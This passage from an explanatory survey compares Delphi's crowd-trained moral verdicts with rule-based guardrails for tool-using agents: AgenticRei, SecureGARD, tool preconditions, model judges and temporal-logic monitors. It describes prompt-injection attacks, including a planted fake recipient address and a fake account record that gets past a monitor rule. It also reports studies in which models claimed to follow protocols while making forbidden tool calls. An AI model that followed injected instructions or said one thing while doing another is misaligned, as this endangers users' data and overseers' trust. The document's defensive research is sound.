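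The most important disagreement is over whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it. Its makers say it only describes what people think. Talat and colleagues answer that a program that judges any new situation prescribes what people ought to do, whatever its makers intend. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them.

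Comparing Delphi to a survey is weak, because a survey reports how many people hold each view and where they live, while Delphi gives one verdict and no percentages. The comparison also fails for a runtime check, where the verdict determines what the user receives. When Delphi was used to select sentences for GPT-2's stories, its annotators' opinions became the standard.

A related objection is that averaging works for facts but not for morals. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that moral judgments have no such true value to converge on, and that the majority can be wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share.

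Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely work from conflicting judgements towards consistent principles, so disagreement in the data doesn't invalidate their approach. They concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts as those philosophers require, and that it can absorb shared prejudices. To measure these prejudices, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in 6.1% of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. After they retrained it with corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public demo, the overall figure fell to 0.7%.

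### A hybrid with hand-written rules

Rawls came to think that collecting judgements wasn't enough, and by 1971 he argued that moral theory has to "work from both ends", with general principles and common opinion correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues tried this in their 2025 paper by adding hand-written rules to Delphi. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten principles of common morality, which includes bans on killing, causing pain and deceiving.

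The hybrid judges a description in five steps:

1. A parser splits it into parts, and GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole.
2. Delphi judges the original, each paraphrase and each part as good, neutral or bad.
3. COMET, a model trained on common-sense knowledge, infers what the event implies, such as its likely causes and effects. A program counts the words in these inferences that relate to Gert's principles, and hand-written rules turn the counts into more judgements.
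4. The program finds every pair of judgements that conflict and decides which judgements to keep.
5. A majority vote among those gives the verdict.

Step 3 again uses a lexicon, but applies it to a text's implications as well as its wording. It could therefore find harm in a description with no moral words, as long as COMET infers the harm.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be that judgement's weight. The program maximises

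Σ wᵢxᵢ + (number of conflicting pairs in which it drops at least one judgement)

Delphi's judgements on the original and the paraphrases each have a weight of 3. Its judgements on the parts and the judgements from Gert's principles each have a weight of 1. Dropping a judgement loses its weight but gains one point for each conflict it had with a judgement that stays. Dropping Delphi's judgement on the original therefore raises the total score only if it conflicts with at least four of the judgements that stay.

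A single rule therefore cannot block an action on its own. In the ethical governor, one active prohibition was enough to stop an attack, but in the hybrid "do not kill" has only limited weight, and Delphi's judgment can outweigh it. As a result, the hybrid is not guaranteed to reject every killing.

It does correct some bad mistakes. Delphi rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but it rates two paraphrases and the phrase "mass genocide" as bad. The hand-written rules add six more negative judgements, and the final verdict is negative. In this example, Delphi's own answers to the paraphrases were already correct.

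The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult, morally charged queries from the public demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. If these are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 35% of queries are morally charged. A designer might prefer it even below that share, because approving of genocide is a more serious mistake than misjudging someone's manners. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gert's principles and how much from asking Delphi the same question in several ways.

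### Tracing a disputed verdict

If a user disputes a GenEth verdict, an engineer can trace the verdict to a clause, and the clause to the ethicist's case that produced it. Delphi's verdicts can't be traced this way, because it has no clauses and its training spread the influence of 1.4 million items across 11 billion parameters. The engineer could search the Norm Bank for items about drums, but finding one wouldn't prove that it caused the verdict about drums at 12:30.

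Talat and colleagues see this as an accountability problem. A crowdworker can answer for a judgement on one situation, but Delphi combines many of these judgements into new verdicts that no crowdworker gave and nobody has to defend. Jiang and colleagues list how to make verdicts traceable among their open questions.

The hybrid makes its verdicts partly traceable, because it records which judgements it kept, which it dropped and which conflicted. If a disputed judgement came from one of Gert's principles, the engineer can check the rule, the word counts and COMET's inferences, and then correct the rule. The engineer can't trace a judgement from Delphi any further than Delphi's answer.

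## AgenticRei: permissions and duties over an ontology for AI agents

AgenticRei, a prototype from June 2026, evaluates what an AI agent is about to do with its tools, such as opening a patient's file or making a payment, whereas Delphi and the moral foundations dictionaries evaluate text. It applies deontic rules to an ontology written in OWL, so an engineer can trace each verdict to a rule.

### Why checks moved to actions

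A model's reply can be a poor guide to its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools and asked them to do things they should refuse. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. All six models sometimes did this. It happened 219 times even when the operator's instructions required the model to check its authorisation before calling any tool. A guardrail that checked only the replies would have classified those runs as safe.

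Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked at requests that five open models had refused in chat. When given matching requests along with tools, the models made an unsafe call in 10% to 52% of cases. The model with the lowest figure, Command R 7B, rarely used its tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. For the worst model, Qwen3-14B, safety reminders only reduced the figure from 63% to 39%. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction in a prompt makes an action less likely but doesn't block it if the model proposes it anyway.

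Actions are also easier to check than prose. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a schema that describes its inputs, so a rule can check the named fields of a tool call. One tool in Gupta and colleagues' tests has a yes/no field for including protected health information, and a rule can forbid "yes" without interpreting a sentence. They wrote 20 rules of this general kind, which fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

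Some fields still contain free text. If the clinic's agent sends the daughter a message, the recipient is a typed field, but the message itself, "Your mother has an oncology appointment on Tuesday at ten", is free text. Gupta and colleagues searched text fields for terms such as "evade" and "contraindicated", so this part of the check still relies on a lexicon.

### How AgenticRei reaches a verdict

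AgenticRei's policy language, Rei, dates from 2003. Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, designed it for places where people's phones and laptops use nearby printers and other devices over wireless links. All three were also on the team that adapted it for AI agents, as Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe. The new system handles each action in three steps:

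1. *Extract.* A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and turns it into a triple of subject, action and resource, such as (scheduling agent, read, file 4071). It also collects any credentials the agent presents and discards those from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. *Evaluate.* A logic engine called RDFox looks for permissions and prohibitions that match the triple. The verdict is permit, prohibit or default-deny, and a permit can come with duties attached. A crash, a timeout or a missing rule results in default-deny.
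3. *Apply.* If the verdict is permit, the action goes ahead and the agent sees any duties along with the result. Otherwise the agent gets a message about the policy violation.

The language model has no part in the verdict, so if an attacker tricks the agent into trying something forbidden, the system still refuses. The system also logs the rule that matched and a code identifying the version of the rules in force, which would help an engineer investigate a disputed verdict.

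AgenticRei repeats the check for every action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns against checking permissions only when the system starts. With only that check, an attacker who later takes over one component could exploit an outdated "allow".

### One ban for a whole class of records

Suppose that in the clinic's ontology, a pediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, and a health record is a kind of protected health information (PHI). The policy's only ban is that no agent may read PHI.

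An agent tries to open a child's cancer file. The extractor produces the triple and adds the fact that the file is a pediatric oncology record. RDFox had already inferred, when it loaded the ontology, that every such record is also PHI, so the ban matches and the verdict is "prohibit". If the clinic later adds genetic test results to the ontology as another kind of PHI, the ban will cover those too without any edits to the ban itself.

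The paper's version of this policy contains no permissions, so default-deny would block every file even without the ban. The ban matters once the clinic adds a broad permission, such as letting scheduling agents read patient files. The permission and the ban then both apply to the cancer file, and someone has to decide which prevails. The 2003 version of Rei has a setting that can make prohibitions override permissions across a whole policy or only for certain agents or actions.

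The deduction also requires someone to have put each record in the right class. If the ontology lists the mother's oncology appointment as a calendar entry and doesn't list calendar entries as PHI, the ban won't apply, and an agent with permission to read the calendar could see the appointment. This is much the same mistake as searching a reply only for diagnoses, although here one new line in the ontology would correct it.

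### A ban that a named authority can override

The second example has three rules:

- No agent may export a regulated dataset.
- An agent may export a regulated dataset if it presents a credential from the compliance authority, which the policy identifies by name.
- The permission has priority over the ban.

| What the agent presents | Does the ban match? | Does the permission match? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
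| No credential | Yes | No | Prohibit |
| A credential from another issuer, stating that the agent acts for a compliance officer | Yes | No | Prohibit |
| A credential from the named authority | Yes | Yes, with priority | Permit |

In the second row, the extractor discards the credential, whatever its content, before it reaches the engine. In the third row, the priority rule serves the same purpose as the ranking that let the clinic's paramedic rule override its disclosure rule.

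As printed, the permission checks who issued the credential but not what the credential is for. An agent with approval to export one dataset could apparently use it to export all the others. A real policy would have to tie each approval to a particular dataset.

### Duties and dispensations

Rei can attach an obligation to a permission. In one of the paper's policies, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The agent receives this obligation with the result of the installation, and a separate program records a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

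The limit Ray proved for gates still applies because the duty comes after the action. AgenticRei guarantees that the duty is recorded, but whether the agent fulfils it becomes clear only after the software is installed.

A dispensation releases someone from an obligation. Kagal and colleagues give the example of a man who no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries. In AgenticRei's finance example, an agent needs the treasury's approval for a high-value payment and must then file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. If the other party belongs to an exempt class, a dispensation removes the duty to report. The agent still needs the treasury's approval, because a dispensation doesn't lift the ban on paying without it.

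### What simpler engines can express

Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy engines now common in industry can only allow or deny an action. By their account, such engines can't express duties that follow from a permission, priorities between named rules, bans on a whole class of things, or trust that depends on an issuer named in the policy. Their main examples are Cedar and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

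Judging by the documentation for both, this seems to overstate the difference. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission, so a separate permission can't lift the export ban. But the ban can include its own exception in an "unless" clause, such as "unless the compliance authority issued the agent's credential". Cedar rules can also cover everything in a hierarchy of resources, which would handle the PHI example if someone arranged the records that way. Open Policy Agent can return any structured data, so a rule could return "allow" together with a duty to notify someone, though another program would have to track the duty.

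Rei's advantage is clearer when the rules come from several authorities. To add an exception in Cedar, someone has to edit the ban. In Rei, a second authority can add a permission and a priority rule without changing the ban, and a higher authority can control who may set priorities. That's useful in a large organisation, but the other engines seem able to handle most of the paper's examples.

### Speed without accuracy

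Each decision took under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, which is fast enough to check every tool call. The logic took less than one millisecond because RDFox computes the class memberships in advance, and the rest of the time went to communication between programs.

The team didn't test AgenticRei on a benchmark, so there are no figures for how many harmful actions it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The prototype simulates its credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature. The biggest gap is probably the extractor. If it labels a cancer file as a general document, RDFox will reason correctly from a false fact, and nobody has measured how often the extractor would make such errors.

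AgenticRei also judges each action separately. A clinic might want to forbid its agent to email outsiders after the agent has opened a patient's file, but the email alone doesn't show whether the agent has opened one. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate of over 90%.

### SecureGARD: facts that change during a task

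The system in *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) does keep track of earlier steps. It is designed to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Its ontology has a fixed part, with rules about types of action, and a changing part, with facts it has verified during the current task.

The rules connect actions to facts in four ways. An action can require a fact, establish it, make it false, or provide evidence for it. Before each tool call, SecureGARD subtracts the verified facts from the required ones and gives one of three verdicts:

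- *Forbidden*: the action goes beyond what the user's request and the security limits allow.
- *Waiting*: the action is within those limits, but a required fact is missing.
- *Ready*: the action is within the limits and nothing is missing.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. In an email, an attacker gives a false address for her and claims it has been verified. Sending an email requires a verified recipient, and a claim in an email can't establish that, so the verdict is "waiting". The ontology indicates that a contact lookup could supply the evidence. The agent does the lookup and finds a different address for Dora, so the verdict on the original call changes to "forbidden". If the emailed address had been genuine, the lookup would have confirmed it and the agent could have finished the task.

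The designers fixed the vocabulary and wrote a starting rule that prohibits any change unless the user's goal or an approved plan revision calls for it. GPT-4o then generated candidate rules from training runs. The system accepted 24 that had support from several independent tasks and passed consistency checks, and froze the ontology before testing.

The team tested SecureGARD on three agent benchmarks with two models, comparing it with an undefended agent and four other defences: Tool Filter, which limits the available tools; Progent, which enforces privilege rules; DRIFT, which combines changing rules with isolation of injected text; and CaMeL, which controls where information can flow. The table gives percentages for the undefended agent, DRIFT and SecureGARD, in that order.

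| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 / 57.3 / 58.8 | 37.3 / 50.3 / 61.6 | 27.3 / 2.3 / 0 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3 / 65.7 / 61.4 | 69.9 / 64.5 / 69.8 | 2.8 / 0.4 / 0 |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 51.7 / 26.5 / 34.8 | 37.7 / 28.5 / 32.5 | 49.1 / 4.7 / 0 |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 23.7 / 29.3 / 35.3 | 14.8 / 16.5 / 22.3 | 10.5 / 2.3 / 0 |
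| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 / 18.3 / 20.0 | 35.7 / 20.3 / 22.5 | 50.0 / 3.1 / 0 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3 / 11.7 / 26.7 | 69.6 / 15.5 / 21.2 | 2.2 / 0 / 0 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of these tests. That alone isn't hard to achieve, since CaMeL also stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks. SecureGARD completed more tasks than DRIFT in almost every comparison.

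SecureGARD can still sharply reduce task completion. On AgentDyn, the undefended Qwen agent completed 73.3% of tasks and fell for 2.2% of attacks. With SecureGARD, it fell for none but completed only 26.7% of tasks, a loss few operators would accept. The tradeoff looks better with GPT-4o-mini, because half the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded.

It's also unclear how much of the security comes from the ontology. The team traced 477 attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, of which about 130 had succeeded against the undefended agent. In 421 of these runs, SecureGARD altered the tools' output before the model saw it, as part of its handling of untrusted text. The model then proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the ontology-based check rejected or delayed such an action in 13. Such an action went ahead in 26 runs, though none achieved the attacker's goal.

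Removing the reasoning about verified facts raised the attack success rate to only 0.21%, or one attack in 477. Removing the starting rule about the user's goal raised it to 1.7%. None of these tests removed the step that alters the tools' output, which may well prevent most of the attacks. The learned rules mattered more on ASB, where they cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero.

Zero successes in 477 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and Xiong and colleagues warn that their result isn't a guarantee. The attacks were the benchmarks' standard ones, so nobody had designed them to get around SecureGARD. The comparison also didn't include a classifier trained to detect injections.

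### Ethical values or compliance rules

Joshi and colleagues describe their aims as security, privacy and compliance, and their policies are the kind that a company's lawyers or security staff might write. The ban on reading PHI protects something of ethical importance, but the ontology in that example only has terms for kinds of record, not for harm or consent. The engine therefore can't infer that a risk to a patient's life should override the ban. Someone has to foresee the paramedic's request and write a permission for it.

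Rei's priority rules also settle conflicts differently from GenEth. GenEth compares how much better or worse each action is on each duty, while the export policy only checks whether the right authority has approved. With a valid credential, the export goes ahead even if it would harm the people in the dataset.

Rei can be used for more than compliance, though. Neufeld's Pac-Man rules linked eating a ghost to benevolence, much as this ontology links oncology records to PHI. The clinic could likewise classify billing for a visit that never happened as deception, and ban deception. AgenticRei could apply that ban to an invoice if the extractor also supplied the appointment records. Most other deception happens in free text, where no typed field would reveal it.

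SecureGARD encodes less of ethics because it is mainly meant to protect the user's instructions from outsiders. If an employee asked the agent to send the false invoice to the insurer, the invoice would be part of the user's goal and the insurer's address would be genuine, so SecureGARD would probably return "ready" unless someone had added a rule that an invoice requires a recorded visit.

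## Symbolic guardrails tested on agent benchmarks

AgenticRei's designers published no figures on how many harmful actions it stops, and the tests of SecureGARD covered only prompt injection. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked how many of the rules that agents are supposed to follow could be enforced by ordinary program code, and whether the agents would still get their work done. They used no ontology. Most of their checks are simple tests inside a tool, such as confirming that a customer owns a ticket before cancelling it.

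### Most benchmarks leave the rules unstated

Code can only enforce a rule that someone has stated, so the team first looked for rules in existing safety benchmarks. They searched preprints from January 2022 to March 2026, narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks for tool-using agents, and sorted them by the policy each gives the agent.

| Policy given to the agent | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
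| None | 49 | The agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but has no instruction to |
| Goals with undefined terms | 19 | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Verifiable rules for the whole job | 5 | An airline agent may not cancel a trip that has begun |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 | Ask permission before clicking a certain button |
| Unclear | 5 | |

A rule is verifiable if someone with the policy and a record of the agent's actions could prove whether the agent complied. Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) contain no verifiable rule.

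CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that tests agents on customer records, contains tasks that contradict each other. In one task, the agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while in another it is supposed to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues had planned to write explicit rules for benchmarks like this one, but gave up because no single rule fitted both tasks.

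All five benchmarks whose verifiable rules cover the agent's whole job test agents with narrow jobs, such as customer service. This makes sense because an airline can list its agent's tools and decide in advance what each must never do, whereas an agent with broad access to someone's computer could take too many actions to list.

### A rule about flown flights, in the prompt and in the tool

τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark, has an airline policy with a rule about trips that have begun. If the passenger has already flown any part of a booking, the agent must refuse to cancel it and transfer the customer to a human. In the benchmark as published, this rule is one line of a long prompt.

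Suppose a passenger flew out on Monday and writes on Wednesday to cancel the whole booking, including Friday's return flight. The agent has to look up the booking, notice that Monday's flight is in the past and apply the rule. But the ticket is business class, and another line of the policy lets passengers cancel business-class tickets. A model that relies on that line will call the cancellation tool, which will cancel the booking because it has no built-in check. Hong and colleagues observed that agents can make this mistake.

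The alternative is a precondition, a condition that must hold before a tool does anything. The tool tests it every time:

1. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the booking number.
2. The tool loads the booking from the airline's database and looks at the status of each flight.
3. It finds that the passenger has flown on Monday, so it stops without changing anything.
4. It returns an error that names the rule and mentions the transfer to a human.
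5. The agent transfers the customer.

The model can still misread the policy, but that no longer leads to a cancelled booking. Grounding is easy here because the airline's records have a field for flight status.

Other preconditions rely on less trustworthy inputs. In one of the team's examples, the cancellation tool takes the customer's ID as an extra argument and compares it with the ticket owner's ID. If the model fills in that argument, an impostor might get it to enter the real owner's ID. Taking the ID from the login session would be safer.

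A precondition also applies only to the tool that contains it. The same policy forbids a change of cabin class once the passenger has flown any part of the booking, and a different tool handles that change. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn the policy into a checklist for each tool, then compared the checklists with the 43 requirements they had found in the policy by hand. The checklists entirely omitted only the requirement about cabin class.

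### How many rules code can enforce

In the second part of their study, Hong and colleagues examined each requirement in three benchmarks. They chose τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants, because both have verifiable rules. To cover medicine, they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. It had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models and an automated hazard analysis, partly to keep their own preferences out of it.

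A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six mechanisms could enforce it. Four are simple: preconditions, a fixed format for tool calls, a hard-coded confirmation step, and fixed reply templates. The other two, temporal logic (rules about the order of events) and information-flow control (tracking where data goes), take more work to build.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable | Share of the enforceable ones that preconditions cover |
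|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow control, so simple checks were enough for the other 95%. All five were in the medical policy. Without that policy, which no clinician wrote or reviewed, 59 of the remaining 69 requirements (86%) would be enforceable.

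Kang and colleagues appear much more pessimistic about the airline policy, classifying 29 of its 43 requirements (67%) as out of reach for a check that sees only the arguments of a tool call. But by their own list, ten of the 29 depend only on a record lookup, like the rule about flown flights, which a tool with database access can do itself.

The remaining 19 depend on the conversation, for instance on whether the customer agreed to the final price. Hong and colleagues count confirmation as enforceable because the software can ask the customer directly and wait for the answer. This works, but it requires changing the product so that nobody has to interpret the conversation.

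### The requirements that are left

Code couldn't enforce the other 33 requirements (26%). Of these, 23 come from the medical policy, nine from τ²-Bench and one from CAR-bench. Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds:

- *Persona and style.* A medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgements.
- *No invented information.* The airline agent may only give information that came from the customer or from its tools.
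- *Set procedures.* The agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- *Common sense.* The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks.

Most of these depend on meaning. A program can't easily tell whether a sentence is neutral, whether the records support a claim, or whether "that delay cost me a night in a hotel" is a request for compensation. Procedures are different because the order of two questions is well defined. The team suggests splitting the agent into stages so it can't reach the second question before finishing the first.

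Going by these examples, few of the leftover requirements call for a value judgement. The agent doesn't have to decide whether compensation would be fair, because the airline has already decided when to pay it. This is partly because the study had already excluded, as unverifiable, benchmarks with instructions such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", which would need a value judgement. The 74% is therefore a share of rules that were already fairly precise, and it doesn't measure how much of ethics code can handle.

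A designer can sometimes rewrite a vague rule as an enforceable one. In the team's example, the compensation tool stays blocked until the customer's response is exactly the word "compensation", so the passenger with the hotel bill would get nothing until they guessed the word. Kang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in PCAS, a rule engine whose published airline policy searches messages for hand-picked keywords and fails when a customer uses different words. The moral foundations dictionaries also handled synonyms poorly.

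Checks on tools also can't stop harm that lies in the reply itself. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail with rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They tested it on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, with rules that let agents read records but not change them. The guardrail cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%, since many of these involve changing something. But 30.2% of the customer service and travel attacks that did their harm through the text of the reply still succeeded, compared with 41.0% without the guardrail.

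### Agents with and without the checks

In the third part of their study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench, 100 in-car tasks and 300 medical tasks. They added 50 medical tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. A language model played the user. The agents always had the full policy in their prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of adding enforcement to the stated rules.

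To count violations in the unguarded runs, the team let the checks record problems without blocking anything. When a check needed an argument that the original tool didn't have, the team paused the run, went back one step, asked the agent to make the same call with that argument, and then resumed the original run. If the agent couldn't supply the argument, the team counted the run as a violation, which may slightly overstate how often the unguarded agents committed violations.

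| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every row. This was guaranteed, because the same program both counts violations and blocks them. The zero count also covers only the rules the team coded. For the medical tasks, they coded 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. One more was already in the benchmark, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage unit for each drug.

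CAR-bench provides a more independent measure, its own policy compliance score, which relies partly on a language model as judge. This score rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

Task completion never fell with the checks, but the evidence that they raise it is weaker than it looks in the table. GPT-5's gain on the airline tasks is one task out of 50, and GPT-4o's gain of six tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The gains on the in-car and medical tasks are statistically significant. However, the 59% for unguarded medical agents comes from a version in which they call eight ready-made tools. In the benchmark's original design, where agents write their own web requests, unguarded agents completed 64% of tasks, though they committed violations in 39% of runs. The guarded agents completed 67%, and that difference could be due to chance.

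### Why a blocked call can help

τ²-Bench grades an agent on the final state of the airline's database, so an agent that wrongly cancels the half-flown booking fails its task. If the tool refuses the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent learns which rule it was about to break. It can then transfer the customer, as it should have done. Hong and colleagues offer this explanation after reading the recorded runs, but they didn't test it separately.

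Sankar and colleagues did test part of it. They ran five Qwen models, all fairly small, on 278 τ²-Bench tasks each, under three conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Blocked calls | Blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 72.7% | | |
| Refusal without a reason | 68.9% | 983 | 34 |
| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 719 | 48 |

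Agents that got no reason when a call was blocked often tried the same call again, and they completed significantly fewer tasks than unguarded agents. Agents that got a reason also completed fewer, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The error message therefore seems to matter, though in this test even a good one didn't help agents complete more tasks than unguarded ones.

The team also wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls blocked for a wrong argument, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tasks were over, so the agents couldn't use its results.

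Poor checks can seriously impair an agent. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which has a language model write Python checks from the policy, on 50 τ²-Bench airline tasks. It blocked between 71% and 79% of the calls that would have changed something. The table shows agents' success rates on a single attempt. It includes the team's own system, PolicyGuard, in which a second copy of the agent's model reads the policy and the conversation before each change.

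| Agent | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 51.0% | 69.5% |

The model-based judge beat the generated code with all three agents. With the judge, every agent also succeeded in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks where it should turn the customer down. When a simpler version of the judge had no access to the conversation, agents failed all 104 runs that required a change, because the judge could not distinguish a confirmed booking from an unconfirmed one.

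PolicyGuard's win over ToolGuard is fair, but nobody has compared PolicyGuard with hand-written preconditions like those of Hong and colleagues, which did not reduce the agents' performance on much the same tasks. The obvious design is to use both, with code checking whether a flight has been flown and a model judging whether the customer has asked for compensation.

Model judges also make mistakes that a precondition wouldn't. Sankar and colleagues had their largest Qwen model judge the unguarded runs, and it flagged 9.7% of them, while the Lean rules found a forbidden change in only about 2%. Some of that gap comes from violations the Lean rules can't detect, because they cover only part of the policy and the judge was given all of it. But when the team audited guarded runs that the judge had flagged, they also found clear errors. For example, it had flagged 18 activations of phone roaming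 that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

### Replaying recorded runs against temporal logic

All of these checks are specific to one job. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead tried five general rules meant for any agent. They tested the rules on recorded runs from published benchmarks, without running any agents themselves. To check the runs, they used MonPoly, a program that checks logs against formulas in temporal logic.

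Each rule requires approval before a certain type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. The rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every action a", and ⧫ means "at some earlier point". The formula requires every destructive action to be approved before the agent takes it. This is much weaker than the airline's precondition, because the passenger who wants to cancel a half-flown trip would approve the cancellation, which would satisfy the formula.

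Grounding relies on keywords in tool names. A tool whose name contains "delete" or "cancel" counts as destructive, and one whose name contains "confirm" or "approve" counts as an approval. The first list of approval keywords also included "ack", short for "acknowledge". This matched the "ack" in "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and switched off every later alarm in that run. The team fixed and reported the error.

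In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion", and then performs a deletion. The run satisfies the formula because the confirmation comes before the deletion, so the check doesn't flag it. This counts as a miss because the run comes from STAC, a benchmark that contains only attacks.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
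|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injections against GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC (attacks built from innocent-looking steps) | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the benchmark |
| R-Judge (agent records labelled safe or unsafe) | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

A false alarm rate of 29.3% is far too high for blocking. At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

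The paper attributes the false alarms to the recordings and maintains that the logic is sound. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contains an approval, because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The second half of the formula is therefore always false, and the rule flags every action of the listed types, as a plain list of keywords would. The effect is worst on the banking tasks, where honest users also move money, and the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

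For comparison, the team examined τ²-Bench's predecessor, τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer clearly gave permission before the agent changed anything. This supports the team's explanation, although τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate. But 88.7% of the runs included a change, so about 36% had a change but no permission that the search recognised. The general rules might well flag many of those runs, so better recordings alone may not make the rules precise.

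Narrower rules helped more. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% under the general rule about money to 24% under this one, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs with GPT-4o, but the same pattern appeared across other models. An attacker could get around the narrower rule in 94% of the flagged runs by planting a line of text formatted like an account record. The team fixed this, with no loss of detection, by trusting only records returned by a lookup the agent had made itself.

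Kekatos and colleagues didn't test a learned classifier or a model-based judge on these recordings. The R-Judge result suggests that either would be most useful for catching harmful text, such as leaked private details or bad advice. Most of that benchmark's unsafe records are of this kind, and rules about types of action can't detect them. In the nearest direct comparison, *AgentTrust* (2026) tested hand-written rules and a general-purpose language model on another set of agent actions. The rules classified 48% of the actions correctly, while the model classified about 84% to 85% correctly and hardly ever blocked a harmless one. Those actions were unlike the ones the rules had been written for, whereas Hong and colleagues knew every tool their agents could call before they wrote any checks.

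## Hazard categories and written policies in today's guardrails

The designer of a public chatbot can't list in advance everything the system will have to handle, as the designer of an airline agent can, so guardrails for text usually start from a list of the kinds of content a company doesn't want. This list contains most of the curated values in a commercial guardrail. In the traditional approach, developers use it to label training examples for a classifier. In a newer approach, they give it to a language model as a written policy along with each text, and the model applies the policy directly.

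### From a list of hazards to a classifier

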